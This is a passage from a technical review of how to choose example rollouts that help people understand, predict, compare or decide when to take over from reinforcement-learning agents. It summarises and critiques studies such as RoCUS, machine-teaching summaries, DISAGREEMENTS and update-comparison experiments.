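where x describes the code, z is random noise, g turns them into an image, and T measures how far the agent's response is from the one the user wants to see. R is a penalty, weighted by α, that discourages codes unlike those of ordinary images. The user can choose any target. One target looks for a large difference between the best and worst actions, much like the range in HIGHLIGHTS. Another looks for states in which even the best action has a low value, which a ranking by critical states would tend to miss.

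This search exposed a flaw in an agent that played Seaquest, a submarine game. Rupprecht and colleagues looked for states in which the agent strongly favoured a particular action. Whichever action they chose, they often got images with the oxygen nearly gone. Surfacing is the only sensible action when oxygen is low, so the agent had apparently not learned to surface for air. They then watched ordinary rollouts and found that it died mostly by suffocation.

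The researchers found a more serious flaw in an agent that drove a simulated car. It had trained among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The researchers generated states in which the agent expected little reward. These showed other cars, red lights and junctions, but never a person about to be hit, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid people. When they tested it in a simulator where pedestrians walked into the road looking at their phones, it ran them over.

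In both cases, Rupprecht and colleagues had to run the agent to confirm what they had inferred from the images. A generated image has no corresponding simulator state, so the agent can't continue from it and a viewer can't see what would happen next. The images can also be inaccurate. An agent that played Pong from reconstructed images scored as well as usual, but in Q*bert, a game of jumping between cubes, the score fell from 64 to 31.

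Another approach is to search through scenarios that a simulator can run. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, look for scenarios that are likely to occur and also produce a behaviour the user has specified, such as swerving. The program draws scenarios and rollouts with probability

p(scenario, rollout | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | scenario, rollout) × p(rollout | scenario) × p(scenario).

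The first factor is high when the rollout shows the behaviour clearly. The last is the developer's estimate of how common the scenario will be in use, which may be quite different from its frequency in training. The program proposes small changes to a scenario, runs the controller, and tends to keep changes that raise the product of the factors. Several thousand runs are typically enough for the tasks Zhou and colleagues studied.

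One way to choose clips is to run many scenarios and keep the most extreme. Another is to sample scenarios in proportion to their probability multiplied by a score for how well they match the behaviour of interest. Suppose a car swerves most violently for farm animals, which it meets on one trip in 100,000, and less violently for pedestrians who step into the road, which happens on one trip in 100. A million simulated trips will include about ten with farm animals, so the five most violent swerves may all involve them. If farm animals get a perfect match score of 1 and pedestrians get 0.3, multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.00001 and 0.003, so the second method draws pedestrians 300 times as often. The pedestrian clips are more useful for a car that will drive only in New York.

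Zhou and colleagues used the method on several robot controllers, some learned and others designed by hand. One controller for a robot arm often failed to reach its target, so they searched for the scenarios in which it came closest. In all of these, the target was to the left of a divider. They made the arm stay further from the divider, which greatly improved its performance and removed the imbalance between the two sides.

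The method grew out of *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which searched for images that a classifier would label with a chosen level of confidence. For example, it found a scene of cubes and cylinders in which the classifier was 97.1% sure it saw a sphere. Ordinary test images contained few such confident mistakes. Classifiers don't produce rollouts, but both methods address the problem of finding informative examples that are rare in existing data.

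A viewer can also search for clips herself. With *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), she describes how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. She might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finishes in lane 4. The system's highway version allows 30,000 different queries. In a debugging task, people with some knowledge of AI did better with this system than with a fixed policy summary.

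Amitai and colleagues' system searches a library of recorded clips, so, like any selection from ordinary rollouts, it can only show situations that were recorded. A developer could cover more situations by adding rollouts from exploratory start states to the library.

### States an agent can reach and states it will meet

Guaranteeing that start states are reachable is useful, but it excludes some of the situations in which agents fail worst. Witty and colleagues found larger errors in the agent's estimates, and shorter games, on the altered boards than in off-policy states. Most people would consider a moved player or a few filled-in lines ordinary variations of the game, but Frost and colleagues' method would never show them if the agent trained only from the standard start.

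Whether an exploratory start can expose a flaw depends on what the exploration policy can change, as well as on how widely it explores. It is less clear that such a start would expose the flaw in the car that ran people over, because the exploration policy controls the car and not the pedestrians. In the original simulator, the policy could never make somebody step into the road without looking. But it could drive the car through a red light towards someone crossing legally and then return control to the agent. The resulting clip might show that the car doesn't brake for people.

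Reachable states can also be irrelevant. A car can reach the wrong side of a motorway through valid steering commands, but its own policy may never take it there. Suppose an agent succeeds from 99% of the starts it will meet in use but fails from half of all reachable states. If the starts are spread evenly over the reachable states, about half the clips will show a failure, and a viewer could reject a good agent. Weighting scenarios by how common they are would avoid this, but only if the developer estimates those frequencies correctly. If she underestimates how often pedestrians step out without looking, the search will give too little weight to the scenario in which the car kills someone.

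## Which examples let a person predict the agent in new situations?

Even when a developer chooses start states well, a viewer sees only a few rollouts and has to guess what the agent does everywhere else. Some rollouts help her guess much better than others. If she sees a self-driving car speed up and cut in ahead of another vehicle, she can guess how it will behave in many other kinds of traffic. She would learn almost nothing about how it treats other drivers from watching it move into an empty lane, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would both do this.

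Machine teaching chooses clips based on this difference. A program models how each example would change a viewer's beliefs, which critical-state methods don't do, and then picks the examples that should bring her beliefs closest to the truth.

### A viewer who infers the reward

Most of this research treats the viewer as doing inverse reinforcement learning. She watches the agent, infers what it is rewarded for, and works out what an agent with that reward would do somewhere new. Huang and colleagues built their 2017 driving study on this idea. They write the car's reward as a weighted sum of features:

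R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₅φ₅.

The five features measure how close the car is to the other vehicle, how much it accelerates, how far it departs from its initial speed, how much it turns, and how far it is from its goal. The weights θ on these features define a driving style. A car with a very large penalty for closeness will brake and merge behind the other vehicle, while one with a smaller penalty may cut in. The viewer needs to know only roughly how the car trades safety against speed, not the exact weights.

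She starts with a prior belief P(θ) about the weights. After watching trajectories ξ₁ to ξ_n, she updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξ_n) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξ_n | θ).

Each factor P(ξ | θ) is the probability the viewer would assign to trajectory ξ if the car's weights were θ. The program is given the true weights, θ*, so it can compute the car's best trajectory in any environment. It then searches for the environments E₁ to E_n whose trajectories maximize the probability she assigns to θ*.

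### How one demonstration rules out half of the possibilities

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) has an example with only two weights, in which a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 points for crossing mud. The viewer knows that steps and mud affect the score but doesn't know either weight. Doubling both weights wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, so only their signs and ratio matter. Each possibility can therefore be drawn as a direction from the centre of a circle.

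The robot now takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. If it prefers this to the direct route, then

w_mud ≤ 2 × w_step.

The line w_mud = 2 × w_step passes through the centre of the circle and cuts it in half. The detour is better in one half, and the direct route is better in the other. If the viewer at first considered all directions equally likely, this comparison rules out half of them and doubles the probability of each remaining direction.

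In the next scene, a detour would take four extra steps. The robot goes through the mud and loses 3 points instead of 4, so w_mud ≥ 4 × w_step. Alone, this comparison would also rule out half of the circle. Together, the two comparisons leave only the directions in which the penalty for mud is between two and four times the penalty for a step, about 3.5% of the circle. A poorly chosen second scene could have ruled out nearly the same half as the first.

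If the viewer already assumes that every step lowers the robot's reward, she starts with only half of the circle to consider, and the first detour rules out 85% of that half.

Researchers call the set of reward weights that make a demonstration optimal its behaviour equivalence class. The smaller this set is, the more informative the demonstration. For each state *s* and action *a* in the demonstration, and each alternative action *b*, the weights must satisfy

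w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) lists the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that keeps adding trajectories until their inequalities cover all those of the complete policy. A perfect learner who has seen these trajectories may still not know the exact weights, but the agent's policy is optimal for any weights she could infer.

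### Viewers who can't see small differences

When Huang and colleagues selected examples for a viewer who makes exact inferences, their program chose a single driving scene. Every other candidate set of weights would have produced a trajectory at least slightly different from the car's in that scene, so one clip was enough to eliminate them all. People are not perfect learners, and to rule out the candidates the same way, a person would have to know the best trajectory for each one and notice the slightest difference between it and the car's.

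Huang and colleagues therefore modelled less precise viewers. The viewer judges a candidate θ by the distance *d* between the trajectory she saw and the best trajectory for θ. Under a *deterministic* effect, she rejects θ if *d* is greater than a tolerance τ. Under a *probabilistic* effect, she multiplies θ's probability by exp(−λd), which never rules θ out completely; λ sets how quickly the probability falls as *d* grows. Either effect can use any of three distances.

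| Distance | What it measures | What the viewer finds hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | How much less reward the observed trajectory earns than the best one, according to θ | Judging small differences in reward |
| Euclidean | The average gap between the two trajectories at each moment | Telling apart trajectories that look alike |
| Strategy | Zero if both trajectories are of the same type, infinite otherwise | Noticing anything beyond the type, such as merging ahead or behind |

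The two effects and three distances can be combined into six models, but only five are distinct, because the strategy distance is always zero or infinite and so gives the same result with either effect. Exact inference is the deterministic reward model with τ set to zero.

The researchers chose the values of τ and λ for which the program found the most examples worth showing, reasoning that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. They did not fit the values to people's answers, so the models rely on a guess about how imprecise viewers are, as well as about the form their imprecision takes.

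The program can't compare every possible set of environments, so it selects greedily, each time adding the environment that most increases the probability of θ*, and stops after ten or when no addition helps. For the deterministic models with a uniform prior, a clip eliminates the same candidates whenever the viewer sees it, so showing it later can't eliminate more new candidates than showing it earlier. This property is called submodularity, and a standard theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible total for any objective that has it. Here, the total is the number of candidates eliminated.

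That guarantee applies to the number of candidates eliminated, so it can be weaker than it sounds. If the best ten clips would eliminate 990 of 1,000 candidates, greedy selection is guaranteed to eliminate only 626. The true weights could then have a probability of 1 in 374 instead of 1 in 10. Greedy selection usually does much better than this worst case.

### The driving study

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples chosen for the exact viewer or for one of the five approximate ones. They then tried to recognise the car's trajectory in six new scenes and received the score that combines accuracy with confidence.

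Most of the approximate models did little better than exact inference. The best one combined the Euclidean distance with the deterministic effect, and people taught with it scored significantly higher than those taught with exact inference (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues picked this model for the test because it had the highest score of the five. A simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.125, so the result is suggestive evidence that the right approximation helps.

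The exact viewer's set contained only one clip, but the number of clips does not seem to explain the result. Across conditions, the number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with how well they did (r = 0.03).

To compare machine teaching with driving scenes the car happened to meet, the researchers showed eight random scenes to another 28 people. Scenes chosen with the best viewer model did better than the random ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and scenes chosen with exact inference seemed to do worse.

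### Seeing only one of two strategies

People's mistakes may explain why the viewer models had helped so little. Each type of driving scene allowed two strategies, such as merging ahead of another vehicle or behind it. People did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither, because they tended to think the car would always use the strategy they had seen.

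Frost and colleagues suspected similar overgeneralisation in their four-room study. An ideal reward learner wouldn't make this mistake, because she would realise that the same reward weights can favour merging ahead when there is room and behind when there isn't.

Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each type of scene. If people had seen the tested strategy, the researchers counted its examples. If not, they counted examples of the opposite strategy as negative. This count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), but the researchers devised it after noticing the pattern in these results, so the correlation is not an independent test.

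Huang and colleagues' revised program first picks examples for the best viewer model. When no further example would noticeably raise the probability of θ*, it adds examples of the strategies still missing, again choosing informative ones. They tested this with new participants, 53 of whom passed the attention check. Some saw the program's selection, and others saw one random scene for each of the eight strategies.

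The combination of viewer model and coverage of strategies scored highest and significantly beat random scenes (p = 0.049), while coverage with randomly chosen scenes did not significantly beat them (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues report no direct comparison between the two sets with coverage, so these results don't establish that the viewer model adds anything to coverage. The general benefit of coverage is also uncertain. They report p = 0.07 for it, but the F-value printed beside it, 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

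A developer who shows the car merging behind someone should also show it merging ahead, if it ever does. This advice is based more on the pattern in people's mistakes than on any of these p-values.

### Do viewers infer rewards or look for similar situations?

Huang and colleagues suspected that inverse reinforcement learning is only part of how people extrapolate. A viewer might also do imitation learning, which means predicting the agent's action in a new state from its actions in similar states, without thinking about what it wants. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built summaries for both kinds of viewer. Given a model *M* of the viewer, they look for the set *T* of *k* state-action pairs that maximises

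ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where π̂(T, M) is the policy the viewer would reconstruct from the summary, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar they are.

For the reward-inferring viewer, they adapted Brown and Niekum's algorithm. For the imitating viewer, they connected all the states in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. Known actions spread through the links to states the viewer hasn't seen the agent act in. The program adds one state-action pair at a time to the examples, choosing the pair that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the other states.

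They then gave each summary to both kinds of simulated learner. One task was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent uses six measurements to decide which of two drugs to give. Another was a grid of coloured tiles, some of which give the agent points and some of which take them away. The table shows how often the learners predicted the right action in states outside the summary, for the summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people.

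| Task | Summary built for | Imitating learner | Reward-inferring learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 76% | 91% |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Reward inference | 24% | 91% |

A mismatch between summary and learner badly hurt predictions in the grid, where guessing among the five possible actions would score 20%. In the HIV task, the imitating learner could still predict well from a summary built for reward inference. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found some summaries that worked fairly well for both learners in the HIV task and in a small version of Pac-Man, but none in the grid. A developer who doesn't know how viewers think could look for a summary that works for both learners, if the task allows one.

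In the experiment with people, 147 participants each studied one summary, predicted nine actions and explained how they had decided. The HIV task used made-up names for the disease and the drugs so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. In this task, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. Those who saw the imitation summary predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for the reward summary (p < 0.001) and 25% for guessing.

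The HIV result fits the idea that a summary should match the viewer's reasoning, but participants may have done better with the imitation summary simply because it showed a wider range of cases. It showed 12 separate states, while the reward summary showed four runs of three consecutive states, and consecutive states probably resembled one another more.

In the coloured grid, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Participants scored about the same with either kind of summary (38% and 37%). People who described inferring rewards predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. But the people who described inferring rewards did no better with the summary built for that kind of reasoning than with the other one, which counts against the idea that a summary works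 better when it matches how a person reasons.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people may imitate more in unfamiliar domains. They had also expected the HIV task to discourage reward inference, because the drugs' effects are hard to predict. To predict the agent's actions from its reward, a viewer has to plan as the agent would, which requires understanding how those actions change the world.

### Choosing examples against likely mistakes

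Lee and colleagues kept the assumption that viewers infer rewards but changed the alternatives that viewers compare a demonstration to. The standard method creates an alternative by changing one action and then letting the robot follow its own policy again. In the mud scene, this produces routes in which the robot steps aside as if to avoid the mud and then walks through it anyway. No reward would lead a robot to do this, so a person is unlikely to think of it and more likely to imagine a whole route that makes sense, such as a long detour around the mud.

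The method of Lee and colleagues looks for demonstrations that contradict such expectations:

1. Start with a set of weights that the viewer might believe in. In their study, this meant any weights for which each action costs something.
2. Draw a sample of weights from this set, and work out which route the robot would take under each of them in every available scene. These are the routes the viewer might expect.
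3. Compare the robot's real route in each scene with the expected ones, and find out which beliefs the comparison would rule out.
4. Show the demonstration that shrinks the set of possible beliefs the most. Remove the beliefs it rules out and return to step 2.

After the viewer has seen the two-step detour, for instance, she knows that the robot is penalized for crossing mud but not how heavily. Many of the weights she still considers possible would also make the robot take a four-step detour. A scene in which it goes straight through the mud instead is therefore a good next choice.

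In 2022, Lee and colleagues tested this with 216 participants and three small grid tasks. Some participants saw demonstrations chosen to counter likely mistakes, and others saw demonstrations chosen by the standard method. Everyone then drew the route they expected the robot to take in new scenes. The two sets had the same number of demonstrations and ruled out the same share of weights by the end, so an ideal learner would have done equally well with either.

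The new method did not significantly change people's overall accuracy (p = 0.49). On the easiest scenes they did worse with it, drawing the best route 83% of the time instead of 90% (p = 0.002). On the hardest scenes they did better, at 44% instead of 37%, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). They also reported more mental effort with the new method. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were hard to understand because they differed so much from what people expected.

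The new method appeared harmful in easy test scenes and useful in hard ones, so a study with only one kind would have missed one of these effects. Lee and colleagues could see both because they estimated difficulty in advance. They calculated how many of the weights that a viewer might still consider possible would lead her to the best route. The fewer there were, the harder the scene should be. Participants drew the best route in 86% of easy scenes, 71% of medium scenes and 40% of hard scenes.

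The researchers also tried introducing the features gradually, for example by teaching the penalty for mud before the value of a recharging station. This had no clear effect, perhaps because each task had only three features.

### Testing viewers along the way

A fixed set of demonstrations can't adjust if a viewer misunderstands one of them. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, addressed this by testing viewers between demonstrations. The program keeps a running estimate of the viewer's beliefs as many candidate sets of weights, called particles. Each demonstration or wrong answer divides the space of weights in two. Particles on the side that fits the evidence keep their probability, while the others lose more of it the further they are from the dividing line.

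Because the program only downgrades candidate beliefs, it can recover if the viewer fails a test on something she seemed to have learned. Exact elimination would already have discarded the beliefs that explain her mistake.

A lesson begins with a few demonstrations on one topic, such as the penalty for crossing mud. The viewer then predicts the robot's route in a new scene. If she gets it wrong, the program shows her the right route, gives another demonstration aimed at her mistake and tests her again. It keeps testing and correcting her until she predicts a route correctly, then starts the next lesson.

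Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups and analysed results from 204 of them, 68 in each group. One group saw only demonstrations, another also got tests with corrections, and the third got the full programme, which added more demonstrations and repeat tests. The typical number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in all three groups. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's predicted route would earn than the robot's best route.

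Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full programme. The full programme reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), mostly because of the harder of the two tasks. The tests-and-corrections group did not differ significantly from either of the others. In the harder task, this group rated the teaching as less usable than the demonstrations-only group did, and several of its members wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

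This evidence is stronger than most in this area, but it supports the teaching method as a whole. The full group practised drawing routes and received corrections, and the final test also involved drawing routes. No group got the same practice with extra demonstrations chosen at random, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from tracking people's beliefs and how much came from practice.

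People's own ratings gave no hint of the improvement. The three groups felt that they understood the robot about equally well (p = 0.41).

Others have changed how the program estimates viewers' beliefs or what viewers have to do. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* uses an algorithm called ValueWalk to estimate what a viewer believes about the reward after seeing the chosen demonstrations. Narayan (2025) borrowed two techniques from school teaching in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted in August 2026. One group of participants explained each of their predictions. Another explained and corrected wrong routes, which Narayan took from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. A control group only predicted routes.

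Narayan tested 39 people and found no significant differences between the groups, either immediately or in a second test a day or so later, which 30 of them took. Between the tests, the groups that used the two techniques improved slightly while the control group got worse. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct routes), although Narayan claims in the abstract that the techniques improved retention. Only eight people from the self-explanation group took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group and perhaps 40.

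Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and only two mainly copied earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot better, as did people who reasoned that way in Lage and colleagues' coloured grid. Narayan reports no significance test for this. It is also unclear whether reasoning about rewards helps people predict a robot, or whether people who are good at such puzzles both reason this way and predict well.

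### Measuring informativeness without people

User studies are slow, so some researchers instead train a computer model on the examples and measure how much it learns. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) does this for a reward function that a neural network learned from expert behaviour. Each explanation is a pair of short trajectories that start in the same state, one from the agent's real rollout and one alternative, with the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer may guess that swerving lowers the reward.

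The proxy for the viewer is another neural network, trained on 800 pairs from a simulated burning building in which the agent rescues people. It then predicts the rewards for new pairs, and the informativeness score is the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards. The proxy predicted rewards much better after training on pairs from the researchers' search algorithms than on randomly generated pairs, but its correlations were no higher than 0.60, which means its predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in rewards.

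The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the explanations are informative for people. Nobody would watch 800 pairs, and a selection method that works well for that many may work poorly for ten. The proxy also receives 46 measurements for each trajectory, such as the time spent using an item, whereas a person has to notice what matters for herself. Preferring short trajectories barely improved the proxy's score, but it may help people much more, because they can follow only a few measurements at once while a network can process dozens.

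Scores can also mislead when the proxy learns too easily. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, a viewer that made exact inferences learned the true weights perfectly from all eight sets of driving scenes, including the random one, so its scores didn't distinguish between the sets. A less capable proxy may rank summaries in a useful order. In the highway study, people made better takeover decisions after seeing summaries from which a computer model had learned more. But a proxy's ranking has to be checked with people for each kind of task. Until then, a proxy is best used to discard summaries from which even a computer can't learn.

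### Known features and an optimal agent

Methods that teach a reward assume that the viewer knows which features matter and only has to learn their weights. Lee and colleagues made this true by telling participants the features, but even that may not be enough. In the coloured grid, Lage and colleagues told people that only tile colour affected the agent's reward, yet some concluded that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen. Passengers in a real self-driving car would have to guess which features matter, such as the weather or the road markings, and might never think of some of them.

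The other shared assumption is that the agent acts optimally for some reward. This was true by design for the cars and delivery robots in these studies, but trained agents often make mistakes. Suppose the designers penalise a car heavily for hitting pedestrians, but it never learns to recognise them at dusk. A viewer who correctly infers the penalty will wrongly predict that the car brakes for pedestrians at dusk.

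Machine teaching could even hide this flaw. A clip of the car failing to brake would suggest that its reward function puts little weight on avoiding people, so the viewer would think the true weights less likely. A program that maximises the probability the viewer assigns to the true weights would leave the clip out. A summary built for imitation learning doesn't have this bias, because its examples are chosen to show what the agent actually does. But if every wrong prediction counts equally, showing a failure that occurs in one state out of a thousand barely improves the summary's score.

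## Which rollouts help a person compare agents or decide when to take over?

Someone choosing between two self-driving cars needs to see where they would act differently and which one gets the better outcome. She doesn't need to predict everything either car will do. The selection rules described so far mostly pick clips for one agent at a time, so they can miss the situations where two agents differ.

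### Why two good summaries can hide a difference

Suppose two cars both brake for pedestrians and stop at red lights, but one weaves through slow traffic and the other waits behind it. HIGHLIGHTS selects moments when an agent's choice matters a lot, so it would probably show both cars responding to pedestrians and red lights. The summaries would look alike, and a buyer might think the cars were interchangeable. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) point out that this can happen whenever two good agents find the same states important and take the same correct action in them.

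Two summaries that look different can still be unhelpful for comparing agents if they show different situations. If one shows a car at a crowded junction and the other shows a car on an empty motorway, a buyer can't tell how the second car would have handled the junction.

### Following both agents from the same moment

Amitai and Amir wrote an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS to deal with both problems. They call *s* a disagreement state if the two policies choose different actions there:

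π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s).

Most environments have too many states to check them all, so the program looks for disagreements along the routes the agents take. With the settings for a highway simulator, it works as follows:

1. One agent, the Leader, drives. At every step, the program also computes what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do in the same state.
2. If the actions differ, the program saves the simulator's state, lets the Disagreer drive for 10 steps and records where it goes.
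3. The program reloads the saved state and lets the Leader continue. The Leader's next 10 steps are the other half of the comparison.
4. After 10 simulated episodes, the program ranks the disagreements by how far apart the two agents ended up. It picks the top five, skipping any that are too similar.
5. The agents swap roles and the program repeats the whole process, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

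Two clips count as too similar if they start or end in the same state, or if they share more than five states. The program also rejects a clip if both agents are in the same state just before the end.

The ranking uses the states that the two agents reach *h* steps after the disagreement:

Im = |V(s^L_{+h}) − V(s^D_{+h})|,

where L is the Leader, D is the Disagreer, and V adds together the two agents' own estimates of how good a state is. Amitai and Amir compare end states because a disagreement can look serious and have no lasting effect. One car may overtake a lorry on the left and the other on the right, each rating the other's choice as poor, and both may be in the same position a few seconds later.

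### When the agents' values are on different scales

Two agents' Q-values can differ simply because their designers used different rewards. If one car's Q-values run from −100 to 100 and the other's from 0 to 10, the first car's estimates will dominate any sum. Amitai and Amir therefore rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q).

The minimum and maximum are over all states and actions. After rescaling, a state worth 60 to the first car and 8 to the second is worth 0.8 to both. V(s) is the sum of the agents' highest rescaled Q-values in state s.

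A single extreme estimate can still distort the ranking. If the first car had once estimated −1,900 for some action, all its values between −100 and 100 would be scaled to between 0.9 and 1. Those values would then hardly affect which disagreements rank highest.

Adding the estimates also cancels out differences in priorities. Suppose a cautious car stays behind a lorry and a fast one overtakes it. The cautious car values being behind at 0.9 and being ahead at 0.4, while the fast car values them the other way round. Both end states total 1.3, so the formula gives the disagreement an importance of zero. The formula works best when both agents agree that one end state is good and the other bad, so it is better for comparing skill than priorities. Yet Amitai and Amir introduce their method partly through the example of buyers choosing between a safer car and a faster one.

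### Do people choose better with disagreements?

In the first study, 74 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to pick the better player from pairs of Frogger agents. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent that saw less of the oncoming traffic averaged 55,000, and an agent with half as much training averaged 50,000. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, while the other saw DISAGREEMENTS clips with both agents on the screen at once.

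The DISAGREEMENTS group was significantly more accurate on all three pairs. For the two pairs that included the expert, Amitai and Amir print p-values of 1.6⁻⁵ and 1.7⁻⁵, presumably meaning 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The result for the two weaker agents was less certain (p = 0.018). The groups did not differ significantly in confidence.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries tended to think the expert was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect this impression came from a single clip in which the frog leaps between logs with no obvious plan. That clip could account for much of the effect in both comparisons with the expert. But it also illustrates the weakness of separate summaries, since viewers couldn't see what the other agent would have done on those logs.

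The study can't separate the effect of which moments were chosen from the effect of how they were shown. DISAGREEMENTS viewers saw both agents start from the same situation, and each agent appeared in ten clips instead of five. To find out how much the selection rule contributes, researchers could start both agents from the moments that HIGHLIGHTS picks and show those clips side by side too.

The second study tested whether people could recognise an agent's priorities. Amitai and Amir trained three highway cars with different rewards, and 45 participants judged which car in a pair cared more about a given goal. Every participant used both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS summaries. When one car was rewarded for speed and driving in the right-hand lane and the other for keeping its distance from other vehicles, people did better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). This was mostly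 because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane.

On one question about the other pair, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). One of these cars had learned to keep a clear lane ahead, but in some clips its lane was already empty, so it drove fast and appeared not to prioritize distance. Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for showing priorities. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, and both results depended on what a few clips happened to contain.

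### Has an update made the agent better?

People also have to compare an agent with its own earlier version. In the 2025 grid-game study by Solomon and colleagues, the agent gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move. Participants marked the actions they disagreed with, and the program switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched their corrections. After each of five rounds, the program announced or showed the change in one of four ways.

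| Group | What participants saw | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A notice that the agent had changed, with no option to refuse | 69 |
| Same board | Old and new versions on the board where they had given corrections | 62 |
| Random board | Old and new versions on a randomly chosen board | 76 |
| Salient contrast | Old and new versions on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The best board to show depended on the question. Salient contrast was best for judging whether an update helped on average across 18 boards, beating both the board where people gave their corrections (p = 0.003) and a random one (p < 0.0001). But showing people the same board they had corrected worked better for judging whether the update had helped on that board. When it had, the same-board group made the right choice 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group (p = 0.004).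 The same-board group also felt that the clips showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

Some of these p-values are probably too small. The test comparing salient contrast with the same board had a statistic of 24,771. If each person counted once, the statistic could be at most 62 × 73 = 4,526, so the test must have treated several choices by the same person as independent.

Solomon and colleagues believe that people assume an update is an improvement unless they see otherwise. The same-board group did accept most of the updates that failed to improve the agent's average score, but they may have done so because the agent improved on the one board each person saw. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's play on the board where people had given corrections, but only 65% improved its average across all boards, so some updates helped on that board but not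 overall. To measure a default preference for updates, the study would have needed a group that chose without seeing either version. The control group saw neither version but was not asked to choose.

Salient contrast also has two weaknesses. First, the program needs the true reward to find the board with the largest difference in scores, but developers often collect human feedback because they can't write that reward down. Second, the largest difference may be unrepresentative. If an update gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 points on the eighteenth, viewers will see only the loss, even though the update is a slight improvement on average.

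At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group (one-sided p = 0.02). Within the salient-contrast group, people who trusted the agent had better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such pattern, which suggests that salient contrast helped people match their trust to the agent's ability.

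### Choosing clips for someone who may have to intervene

Deciding when to take over is also a comparison, this time between what the agent will do and what the person would do instead. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) gives a formal version of the problem. At any step, a person can stop the agent at a cost *c* and act in its place for *h* steps. In effect, she should do so when

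(expected reward if she takes over) − (expected reward if the agent continues) > c.

Suppose a passenger loses 3 points by taking over from a self-driving car. She should take over if the car is about to miss its exit, which would lose her 10 points, but not if it is about to make a pointless lane change, which would lose her a tenth of a point. The researchers use a similar example to criticise summaries designed to help people predict as many of an agent's actions as possible. A car may often change lanes aimlessly on an empty road, but a passenger gains little from being able to predict this.

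They propose three ways to score a candidate summary. Two of them train several neural networks on all the recorded episodes, and several more on the summary alone, to estimate the agent's Q-values. The first score is the average of

Var(Q̂_summary) / Var(Q̂_all),

where each variance measures how much the networks in one set disagree with each other. A low score is better. The researchers hope that this will favour summaries with complicated situations, in which even networks that have seen every episode disagree. The second score is the average squared difference between the two sets' mean estimates, and again lower is better.

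The third score uses a classifier trained on the summary to predict the agent's actions in new states. It is the average of log P(a|s), where P(a|s) is the probability the classifier gives to the agent's actual action a in state s, so higher is better. To optimize any of the three scores, a genetic algorithm starts with random sets of episodes, keeps some of the best, and combines episodes from pairs of good sets to make new ones.

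None of these scores accounts for the drawbacks of taking over, how many steps the person would act for, or what she would do. The researchers tested only the third score with people, and their own objection about the empty road applies to it, because the score is higher for correct predictions whether or not the action matters. The rule they tested therefore does not yet suit the decision it was meant to support.

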